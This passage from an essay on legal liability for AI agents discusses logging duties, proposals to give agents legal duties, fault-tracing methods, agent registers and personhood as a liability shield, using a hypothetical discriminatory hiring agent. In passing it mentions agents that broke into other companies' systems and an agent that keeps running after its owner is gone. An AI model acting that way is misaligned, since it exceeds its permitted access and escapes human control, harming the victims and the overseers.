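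Most of these problems come from what the statutes omit, and legislators could fix many of them without merging the roles. They could require in every statute that someone logs the agent's actions, that the people it affects can find out whose agent it was, and that someone can stop it. A proposal in Solicitors Journal would attach legal duties to whoever lets an AI agent act without prior human review. In Sacramento that is the staffing firm, which could identify itself in the rejection email and switch the agent off. It could not log what happens on the vendor's servers, so the logging duty would have to fall on the vendor.

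### Legal duties for the software itself

Several scholars want to go further and give AI agents legal duties. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) points out that present law imposes duties only on persons, so an AI agent, like a cow, has no legal duties to follow. In *Law-Following AI*, he and his co-authors propose making AI agents "legal actors", with duties but no rights.

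They answer the objection that software is only a tool with the example of a knife. People blame a stabbing on the stabber, but if a knife could perceive that it was about to become a murder weapon and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Kolt reaches a similar view from the example of a start-up whose AI agents scrape websites, study patents and write glowing financial forecasts. Each of those acts either complies with the law or breaks it, regardless of who is liable.

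Under this proposal, the agent in Sacramento would itself owe a duty not to discriminate, so it would have to refuse if the firm told it to prefer applicants under 40. The agent still couldn't pay a fine, so the legal pressure would fall on humans and companies. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that legislators could regulate anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an AI agent that doesn't follow the law. For example, a developer might owe a duty of reasonable care, while a company that deployed the agent might be liable even if it had been careful.

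They most want to begin with government, where immunity rules block many lawsuits, and they would test agents there before deployment. They don't want to rely on lawsuits because breaches can be hard to detect, causation can be hard to prove, and a company may not have the money to pay.

Driving law already applies this idea on a small scale. Utah's code makes the driving system "responsible" for obeying traffic law. The clause is useful because it specifies what a company's software has to do, but a separate law was needed to decide who pays the injured.

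*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that engineers can't build legality into a trained model as they would build a limit into ordinary code, because nobody can reduce the model's behaviour to fixed rules. O'Keefe and colleagues partly avoid this problem by relying on models that can read statutes rather than on statutes translated into code. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4, a model from 2023, applied legal rules correctly 82% of the time but recalled them correctly only 59% of the time. Newer models are much better, but a model can know the law and still break it, as the agents that broke into other companies' systems in July presumably knew the hacking statute.

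Perfect obedience to the law might not be enough either. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that conduct that is harmless when humans do it can be harmful when AI systems do it at great speed or scale. A recruiter who dislikes gaps in a CV may keep an applicant out of one job, but an AI agent with the same mild preference, working for 3,000 employers, could keep her out of work for years, perhaps without breaking the law at any of them.

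### Tracing fault through the software

Mukherjee and Chang would leave legal duties with humans and companies and give courts better evidence. Under their "Operational Agency", a court examines three things about the software: the goals its design makes it pursue, as evidence of intent; what it could predict, as evidence of what its makers could foresee; and its safeguards, as evidence of how careful its makers were. The court then draws a graph connecting each company to the software and assesses how much each connection contributed to the harm.

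This method could defeat a hiring vendor's claim to be a neutral toolmaker. Training its model to find people who resemble a client's past employees is evidence of what the vendor wanted. If its own tests showed lower scores for older applicants, the vendor could have foreseen the harm. The staffing firm's share of responsibility would depend on whether it chose the tool carelessly or ignored a warning. A developer could also use the method in its own defence, for example by showing that a user deliberately bypassed reasonable safeguards.

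Mukherjee and Chang concede that courts may struggle to trace new and unexpected behaviour to a particular design choice. Their method also depends on records the vendor controls. They would treat a developer as knowing about any risk its software's logs identified. That is fair, but it gives developers a reason to log less, so the proposal would work much better if the law required logs.

It would also help some claims more than others. In a negligence case over the July break-ins, evidence about the companies' safeguards would be very useful. In a criminal case, a judge would have to accept the software's design as a substitute for human intent, and few judges are likely to send anyone to prison on that basis.

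### Registering AI agents

Registration would help the rejected applicant most directly, because she could look up the agent and find the companies behind it. Leibo and colleagues describe two kinds of register. An individual register records each agent separately, with a lasting identity, verified code and perhaps a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks the rules. A relational register records an agent's relationships, such as who supervises it and which organisation it works for. After a harmful act, the individual register would support action against the agent, while the relational register would also have consequences for its supervisor and colleagues.

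In either case, an agent without a valid registration could not legally do business. Companies that run large AI models would check an agent's credentials before serving it. A court could revoke the registration, which would be a stronger penalty than seizing a copy of the software. Leibo and colleagues also suggest a digital version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund or insurance policy to cover damage the agent might cause.

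An owner could evade this by copying the agent and registering the copy under a new name, much as a dishonest builder closes one company and opens another. The register would therefore have to record where each agent came from and limit what a sanctioned owner could create next. A fraudster might not register, since anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers, where no model company checks credentials. A register would work best for businesses such as the staffing firm, which want to keep trading under their own names.

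A simpler rule would require every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor. Leibo and colleagues think this would fail too often. The sponsor might hide behind anonymous companies, argue that it had not controlled or foreseen the agent's decision, or die while the agent kept earning enough to pay for its servers.

A legislature can easily solve the last problem by making the sponsor pay without proof of control, as Utah has done, up to a limit, for owners of driverless cars. It is harder to deal with an agent that keeps running after its owner is gone. But a company usually runs the computers the agent depends on, and the law could require that company to switch the agent off when nobody claims it. That seems a better first step than making the agent a legal person.

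### Personhood as a shield

Others would let AI systems act through companies. Brensing proposes an operating company for the AI system, with a limited purpose, under a holding company that humans control. He also cites Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, who note that agents could sue and be sued in their own names only if they had assets that a court could seize. Utah's ban on AI personhood might not prevent an arrangement like Brensing's, because the company, not the software, would be the legal person.

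Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned against AI personhood in 2017. As Ning and Ding summarise the argument, personhood could allow "responsibility laundering", in which humans hide behind an artificial person that takes the blame. Suppose the vendor in Sacramento put its agent into a company with $10,000 in the bank. If 560 rejected applicants won their case, they would get less than $18 each.

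Brensing proposes making the holding company ultimately liable. This removes the liability shield, but also much of the reason for the arrangement, because the applicants could have sued the holding company in the first place. The arrangement would still provide separate accounts and a clear limit on what the AI system may do, but a regulator could require both without creating another company.

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that an autonomous system could run an American limited liability company without new legislation, because existing statutes don't expressly require human involvement. Lynn LoPucki replied that such companies would help people evade responsibility and break the law. Brensing says that rules requiring companies to disclose their real owners have partly addressed this concern. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from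 the federal disclosure rule, so an applicant could win a judgment against such a company and still not know who owned it.
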